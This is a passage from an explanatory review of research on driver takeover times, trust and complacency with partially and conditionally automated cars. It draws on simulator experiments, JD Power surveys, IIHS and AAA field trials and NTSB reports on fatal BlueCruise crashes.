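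DinparastDjadid and colleagues fitted separate models for the 15th, 50th and 85th percentiles, using a Bayesian version of the method that gives a best estimate and a range of plausible values for each effect. The time budget, the event and the visual surroundings affected the 85th percentile differently from the median, and usually more strongly. The difference was clearest for the revealed stopped car, longer time budgets and simpler surroundings.

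In a meta-analysis of 129 studies, Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with a longer mean takeover time usually had a wider spread too (a correlation of 0.82), so a high mean is a warning that some drivers may take much longer. But a designer can't tell from the mean how many seconds the slow drivers need. Even the 85th percentile leaves out the slowest 15%, which is a lot of people if a carmaker sells a million cars.

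### A model of the decision to act

DinparastDjadid also modeled how drivers decide when to act, using 235 responses to the slow vehicle and the revealed stopped car. In the model, the driver keeps separate running totals of the evidence for braking and for steering. This evidence comes mainly from looming, or how quickly the vehicle ahead grows in the driver's view. The driver brakes or steers depending on which total reaches a threshold first.

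Models of this kind usually keep the threshold fixed. But some drivers with long time budgets took over before the vehicle ahead was growing fast enough for a person to notice, so they must have been responding to the request itself. DinparastDjadid therefore made the threshold fall from the moment of the request:

- Threshold = 1 − slope × time since the request

If the threshold falls by 0.2 per second (an invented rate), it is down to 0.4 after three seconds, so much weaker evidence is enough to make her act.

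The model matched drivers' choice between braking and steering 96% of the time, but DinparastDjadid fitted it to each response separately and kept only the settings that came close to the observed time, so the figure is less impressive than it sounds. The model could also produce the same takeover for a driver who started with a good idea of the situation as for one who started with a poor idea and a faster-falling threshold. Its times were too short when a stopped car was revealed, perhaps because it left out the time a surprised driver needs to take in what she sees.

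A better version of the model could let engineers simulate thousands of takeovers before putting anyone in a car. For now, the model is a plausible explanation of why drivers respond to a request before they can see a problem.

### What happens outside the simulator

Nobody gets hurt in a simulator, so some participants may take their time, and the slowest takeovers could be quicker on a real road. But a participant who has ten takeovers in one session expects another, while a driver on her way to work may not have had one for months and could respond more slowly.

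Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found large differences between simulators and real cars. The average takeover time was 1.14 seconds in 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, compared with 2.72 seconds across the studies in Zhang's meta-analysis. The simulator may not explain the whole difference, because manufacturers usually test with trained drivers who are watching the road, and such drivers should be faster than someone doing a trivia quiz.

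Takeover times are even harder to apply to Level 2. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) points out that drivers at this level often step in without any request, so there is no request to measure from. The researchers instead measured the time from the driver's first action to the automation's disengagement. A Level 3 result such as 3.72 seconds therefore doesn't show how quickly a Level 2 driver will notice a mistake that the car hasn't announced.

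The first touch of the brake is also a poor guide to whether the driver then avoids the crash. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) studied what they call the takeover buffer, the time left after the driver takes control. They had 57 drivers in a Level 3 simulator steer around a collision after a 7-second warning, a length that many experiments use. In denser traffic, drivers braked harder, came closer to crashing and felt they had less time. A buffer of about 5 to 6 seconds gave the best results for safety and comfort.

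Drivers with a buffer of 5 to 6 seconds may have done well because they were quick or skilled, rather than because they had a longer buffer. Every driver had 7 seconds, so these were the drivers who took over within 1 or 2 seconds.

Still, the two experiments together suggest how much time drivers should get. If a driver needs 3.72 seconds to respond to the revealed stopped car and another 5 to 6 seconds to deal with it, the system should allow about 9 to 10 seconds. Using the mean of 2.34 seconds instead would give only 7 to 8. Mercedes-Benz gives drivers 10 seconds, according to Liang and colleagues.

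A car can't always give the driver a long time to take over. At 55 mph, giving 9 seconds of warning means detecting the problem from about 220 meters away. In the Iowa experiment, the takeover request could come while another vehicle was still hiding the stopped car. A real car's sensors may not be able to detect a stopped car hidden that way.

Too much time can also be a problem, because drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm. The studies that Liang and colleagues reviewed recommended between 5 and 15 seconds, depending on the situation and on how the researchers defined a good takeover. Liang and colleagues therefore favor adaptive time budgets, in which the car predicts how long the particular driver will take in the current situation and adds a buffer.

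Takeover time is difficult to predict. In *Predicting drivers' takeover time for safe and comfortable vehicle control transitions*, Liang, Calvert and colleagues (2025) found that a useful predictor was drivers' sense of their own spare capacity, the difference between what they feel able to handle and what they feel the task demands. Once the model included it, adding 13 characteristics such as age and driving skill did not significantly improve accuracy. But the drivers rated their spare capacity in a survey after each takeover, and a car would have to estimate it before issuing the request. The car would also have to allow for the driver being slower than predicted, which is the problem the 85th percentile was meant to address.

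## Trust and complacency in simulators, surveys and on the road

A driver using Level 2 automation may get no takeover request, so her safety depends on whether she is still watching the road. Lee and See's account implies that drivers watch less as they trust the car more. Testing this requires tracking trust during the drive, but a questionnaire at the end gives only one number for the whole trip. Lee's group tried to measure trust from how drivers used the pedals instead.

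### Reading trust from the pedals

For *Assessing Drivers' Trust of Automated Vehicle Driving Styles* (online 2019, print 2021), Lee, Liu, Domeyer and DinparastDjadid put people in a simulated car that was fully automated, far above Level 2. The car drove in an aggressive, moderate or conservative style through four types of intersection, with or without a stop sign and with or without crossing traffic. Participants pressed the accelerator or the brake to show that they disliked its driving.

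A passenger would easily feel the difference between the styles. In a later experiment by the same group, the conservative car stopped about 30 feet short of the line, waited two seconds and pulled away gently. The aggressive car came within 16 feet of the line, paused for less than a fifth of a second and accelerated more than twice as hard.

At many intersections a driver presses nothing, and at others she may press lightly or hard. A plain average would hide the difference between a driver who often taps the brake and one who occasionally stamps on it. The researchers therefore used a two-part model, which Lee summed up in his 2019 talk as "how often and how much". A simplified version in the standard form is:

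- How often: log(p / (1 − p)) = a₀ + a₁ × gap + u
- How much: m = b₀ + b₁ × gap + v
- Average press: p × m

Here p is the chance that the driver presses the brake at an intersection, m is how far she presses it when she does, and the gap is the distance between the car's driving style and her own. The terms u and v account for drivers who are more likely to press the brake, or who press it farther, whatever the car does. The full model also includes the car's style and the type of intersection.

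In an invented example, a₀ = −1.4, a₁ = 0.7, b₀ = 20 and b₁ = 1, and the driver's u and v are zero. If the car drives exactly as she does, she brakes at 20% of intersections and pushes the pedal 20% of the way down, so the average press across all intersections is 4%. With a gap of 2, she brakes at 50% of intersections and pushes the pedal 22% of the way, so the average nearly triples to 11% even though she presses only slightly harder when she brakes.

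Lee and colleagues found that the more the car's driving style differed from the driver's own, the more often the driver braked, but the size of the difference had little effect on how far the driver pushed the brake pedal. Drivers braked more often and harder when the car drove aggressively, and they pressed the accelerator more often and harder when it drove conservatively.

Pressing the accelerator and pressing the brake probably don't both measure trust. Someone who presses the accelerator in a hesitant car may trust it completely but be in a hurry. According to Lee's slides, drivers pressed the accelerator after a run of slow intersections, which suggests impatience. *Physiological Assessment of Driver Trust in Automated Vehicles under Distinct Driving Styles* offers preliminary evidence for treating the two pedals separately, since aggressive and hesitant driving produced distinguishable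 patterns in people's brain activity and eye movements.

### When the car runs a stop sign

In 2023, Amudha Kamaraj, Lee and four colleagues used drivers' pedal use to predict who would catch a mistake by an automated car. They recruited 24 drivers in Madison, aged 25 to 55 but with an average age of only 29. Each driver took six automated drives without errors, two in each of three driving styles. On the seventh drive, the car failed to stop at a stop sign.

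The researchers told participants that the car was fully self-driving, but also asked them to monitor it, pressing the brake if it was going too fast and the accelerator if it was going too slowly. Participants were thus doing something like Level 2 supervision in a car described to them as well above Level 2. One co-author, Joshua Domeyer, was affiliated with both the university and Toyota's Collaborative Safety Research Center, which helped pay for the study.

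Kamaraj and colleagues treated drivers as more trusting if they spent less time pressing the pedals during the six good drives. They timed each driver's response to the error from 963 feet before the stop line, where the conservative car would normally have begun to slow. Response times fell into two clusters, so they used a mixture model. It assigns drivers to two groups at random, fits a line to each group relating earlier braking to response time, moves each driver to the group whose line fits them better, and repeats.

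In one group, all 15 drivers braked before the stop line, typically after about 10 seconds, regardless of how much they had braked before. The other group had eight drivers, including all five who braked too late or not at all. For that group, the fitted line predicted a response time of 18.6 seconds for a driver who had never braked on the good drives, and about 0.9 seconds less for each second of braking on those drives. Late responders also reported more trust on a questionnaire, averaging 2.42 compared with 1.68 for early responders. Time on the accelerator was not predictive.

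The proposed explanation is complacency. A driver who has seen the car stop at every sign comes to expect it to stop at the next one. When it fails to slow down, she may not be looking, or she may assume it will brake late, as she has already seen it do in the aggressive style.

This is plausible, but the experiment can't show that six perfect drives made anyone complacent, because nobody drove a less reliable car for comparison. Parasuraman and colleagues provided better evidence in older laboratory work, where people detected fewer errors when automation had been constantly reliable than when its reliability varied. In another experiment, Körber and colleagues (2018) encouraged trust in some drivers and lowered it in others, and the trusting group took longer to respond in a dangerous situation.

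The Kamaraj result has other problems. Braking was used to measure both trust and response, so drivers in the habit of pressing the brake may have responded faster for that reason alone. The pedals were also disconnected, so a driver who had worked out that braking did nothing had little reason to brake at the stop sign, whether or not she trusted the car. Earlier braking explained 92% of the variation among the eight drivers partly because the method had picked those eight because their data lay near a line.

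### What people say about cars that drive themselves

Trust can also be too low. Lee and Kristin Kolodge of JD Power, a market research company, examined attitudes to self-driving cars in a study published online in 2019 and in print in 2020. JD Power had asked nationally representative samples of 7,947 US drivers in 2016 and 8,517 in 2017 how much they would trust a self-driving vehicle to operate without a human driver's input. Respondents gave a rating and could explain it in their own words. Few of them had probably ridden in such a car, so the answers concern trust before experience and provide little evidence about Level 2.

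Lee and Kolodge sorted the comments with structural topic modeling, which groups words that tend to appear in the same comments into topics. It treats each comment as a mixture of topics, so a complaint might be 70% about hacking and 30% about losing control. It also estimates how the mixture varies with the year and the rating, so researchers can see which topics go with high trust.

They found 13 topics. "Tested for a long time" was strongly associated with high ratings and "Hacking & glitches" with low ones. Ratings were less favorable in 2017, when more people mentioned accidents involving self-driving cars and more said they would trust the technology once it was mature. One such respondent wrote, "I do not trust this type technology at this point of development".

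Topics associated with low trust don't necessarily cause it. Someone who dislikes the idea of automated driving may mention hacking because it sounds like a good reason. Others admitted they couldn't explain their discomfort and simply liked being in charge.

Lee connects that feeling to dread risk, the psychologist Paul Slovic's term for risks that people can neither observe nor control. According to Lee's slides, people perceive a dread risk as 1,000 times as large as a controlled one. If that is roughly right, people who accept the danger of their own driving might reject a much safer driverless car. Lee proposes letting people see what the car is doing and giving them some way to direct it.

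He also argues that people base trust on society and relationships as well as experience, and that this changes how a failure feels. A passenger who trusts a car because of its performance is disappointed when it brakes late. If she instead trusts the company's good intentions, she feels betrayed when she learns that it hid a defect, even if her own car has always driven well.

Nearly a decade later, Americans are better informed and not much more confident. JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) reports an April survey of 2,898 vehicle owners, in which 58% correctly identified full automation, up from 43% in 2024. The company's index of comfort and willingness to buy stayed at 39 out of 100. It had been 37 in 2023. (The index combines seven measures, so it isn't comparable with the ratings that Lee and Kolodge used.)

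The 2026 answers fit Lee and See's idea that trust involves vulnerability, since fewer owners had high trust in a self-driving car when they had much more to lose. While 54% had high trust in it to pick up food, only 31% did when it was carrying children.

Some of this distrust looks excessive. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that Waymo's driverless Level 4 cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. But JD Power's respondents were judging self-driving cars in general, and other companies' cars may not be as safe as Waymo's.

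### Level 2 on real roads

People who own Level 2 cars are more likely to trust them too much. Huang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond adaptive cruise control and lane centering control*, surveyed 287 users in China, about half of them Tesla owners and nearly all men. Respondents' average ratings were 8.2 out of 10 for familiarity with the systems and 4.1 out of 5 for trust. Only 27 respondents, or 9%, had a relatively strong mental model of adaptive cruise control (ACC) and lane centering.

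Several groups have lent people cars and filmed them to see whether such drivers watch less over time. In a four-week trial with 20 volunteers near Boston, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and MIT found that drivers became more disengaged the longer they used partial automation, according to US DOT's *Continued Use of Automated Driver Assistance Systems* (2020). They used their phones, fiddled with the car's electronics and took their hands off the wheel.

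IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports two more month-long trials. In one, 29 people drove a Volvo whose Level 2 system required hands on the wheel. They ate, groomed themselves and used electronics more often with the system on than with it off. Two groups of drivers became more distracted in the second half of the month, as Lee's account would predict. A third group, recruited because they drove a lot on motorways, was distracted more than 30% of the time from the beginning, without first experiencing weeks of reliable service.

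The other trial followed 14 drivers new to Tesla's Autopilot over about 12,000 miles. The car issued 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles, and roughly half came when the driver already had a hand on the wheel. Between the first week and the fourth, initial reminders became 26% more frequent per mile, while the number that escalated fell by 64%. Drivers had learned how long they could ignore a reminder and how to silence it by nudging the wheel. They also looked away from the road more around the alerts than they had at first.

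Trust may have contributed to this. In Lee and See's feedback loop, drivers update their beliefs about how well the automation drives. But these drivers were also learning what the car's supervision allowed, and a driver could exploit that knowledge without trusting the steering any more than before.

The AAA Foundation's results are the hardest to reconcile with Lee's view because they support the complacency account. In *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior* (2023), 30 people new to automation took home Level 2 cars for six to eight weeks. At the start, their responses to signals in a test suggested that they worked harder with the automation on than off, perhaps because they were monitoring it closely. By the end, they were paying less attention on easy stretches of road. System warnings became more frequent, and drivers said they were more comfortable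 not monitoring closely.

But stated trust did not appear to influence attention, use of the automation or plans to use it. Drivers had the system on more than 70% of the time throughout, and use didn't rise as they got to know it. They did more side tasks over time, but the increase wasn't clearly limited to automated driving, so they may just have been getting comfortable in a borrowed car. With only 30 drivers, the study could have missed a modest effect of trust, but it does not support the idea that asking drivers about trust will identify the inattentive ones.

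Design seems to matter as well. Some Level 2 systems stay on when the driver adjusts the steering within the lane, much like the shared steering wheel that Merat and Lee praised. According to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, owners of cars with these systems were 40% to 48% less likely than other owners to say they would stay hands-free when the driving became nerve-racking. These figures are based on owners' answers, not on observations of their driving.

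### What the crashes add

*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), covers two crashes in early 2024. Both involved Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise, a hands-free Level 2 system. In San Antonio, a Ford going about 75 mph hit a stationary Honda and killed the Honda's driver. In Philadelphia, a Ford going 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone hit two stopped cars and killed their drivers. Neither the Fords nor their drivers braked or steered before impact.

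In both cases, a vehicle ahead had just swerved to avoid the stationary cars. Drivers in the Iowa simulator were slowest to take over when a lane change revealed a stopped car in the same way, and they had received a takeover request.

The NTSB listed overreliance on the automation in the probable cause of each crash. The San Antonio driver had been looking repeatedly at the car's screen, and Ford's monitoring system reset its distraction timer after even a brief glance at the road. The Tesla drivers learned to do something similar by nudging the wheel. The Philadelphia driver was also impaired by alcohol and probably using her phone, so it is harder to say how much the automation contributed. The investigators couldn't measure either driver's trust, so they inferred overreliance from behavior, but a driver may look at a screen out of bad habit as well as trust in the car.

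Crash statistics don't show whether complacency makes Level 2 cars more dangerous overall. IIHS (2024) studied Nissans and BMWs that were five to eleven years old and found little evidence that partial automation prevented crashes. Nissan Rogues with the Level 2 system had 62% fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues with no crash avoidance features, while Rogues with collision warning, automatic braking and ACC had 54% fewer. But the apparent benefit was just as large on slow roads, where drivers have little use for the system. Better headlights may explain some of it.

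IIHS's view had not changed by June 2026, when Jessica Jermakian, its head of vehicle research, said of ACC and lane centering, "We don't see a benefit from that type of technology" (quoted in Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work*).

Lee's account could explain the absence of a benefit, since longer following distances might prevent some crashes while inattention causes others. An equally compatible explanation is that the systems make hardly any difference because most drivers switch them on only occasionally. The IIHS data don't show whether the automation was on when a car crashed, so they can't be used to tell which explanation is right. The federal database of Level 2 crashes wouldn't be much help either, because NTSB concluded that it probably misses some of them.

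### Do the measures capture trust?

The AAA Foundation's result would be less damaging to Lee if questionnaires were a poor way to measure trust. In *Dissociation of subjective and objective measures of trust in vehicle automation* (2025), Petkac, Sato and colleagues compared two questionnaires with the position of drivers' hands. They told some of their 25 participants that they were supervising a Level 2 car and others that they were in a Level 3 car, though the simulator behaved the same way for both groups. Everyone then went through eight near-collisions.

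The researchers scored hand position from 1 (resting away from the wheel) to 5 (at the top of it), on the theory that people who trust the car less keep their hands higher. The Level 2 group averaged 3.60 and the Level 3 group 2.45, which suggests that the Level 2 drivers trusted the car less. Neither questionnaire showed a significant difference between the groups. Contrary to the theory, the Level 3 drivers who reported the least distrust held their hands highest.

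Petkac and colleagues suggest that drivers' memory of their trust had faded by the time they filled in the questionnaires, and that behavior captures something the questionnaires miss. The gap between the groups has a simpler explanation. The researchers had told the Level 2 drivers, but not the Level 3 drivers, to keep their hands on the wheel, so hand position may have measured obedience to that instruction rather than trust.

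Lee's pedal measure has a similar weakness, because his participants pressed the pedals when asked to comment on the car's speed. A driver might think the car is a little fast and still be sure that it will stop. Kamaraj and colleagues found that late responders reported more trust, which is somewhat reassuring, but only five drivers responded late.

Asking drivers about their trust during a drive may work better than asking them afterwards. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, paused a Level 3 simulator at red lights and stop signs and had 16 drivers rate their trust, their mental workload and the risk of an accident. In their model, each driver has a personal threshold for each of the three, and uses the automation if trust or workload is above its threshold or perceived risk is below its threshold. Trust, perceived risk or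 both accounted for most drivers' switching between automated and manual driving, and workload mattered for only one driver.

This supports the link between trust and reliance in Lee's theory, and the thresholds resemble those in Gao and Lee's equations. But the evidence is modest, because the model fitted only some of the drivers well, and Jeevanandam and Jain tested each driver's model on the same drive they had used to build it.

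Their result can also be reconciled with the AAA Foundation's. The simulator drivers decided whether to use the automation as they passed in and out of construction zones, and their trust could change within minutes. The AAA drivers answered occasional surveys over several weeks, which can't pick up a drop in trust that lasts for one construction zone. If trust changes that quickly, a driver's general opinion of her car will be a poor guide to whether she is watching the road at a given moment.

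Surveys like Lee and Kolodge's are still useful for finding out why people won't get into a driverless car, since that decision depends on a general opinion. Kamaraj and colleagues suggest that carmakers could track pedal presses over long periods to predict which drivers will miss an error while supervising the automation. That would be harder in a real Level 2 car than in their simulator. Pressing the brake normally switches ACC off, so drivers can't use it to register mild unease, and a driver who never brakes may be complacent or may have had nothing to brake for. A record of where a driver looks over several minutes would be more direct evidence of whether she is watching the road, and the NTSB has asked Ford to have its cars detect and warn about distraction that accumulates in this way.
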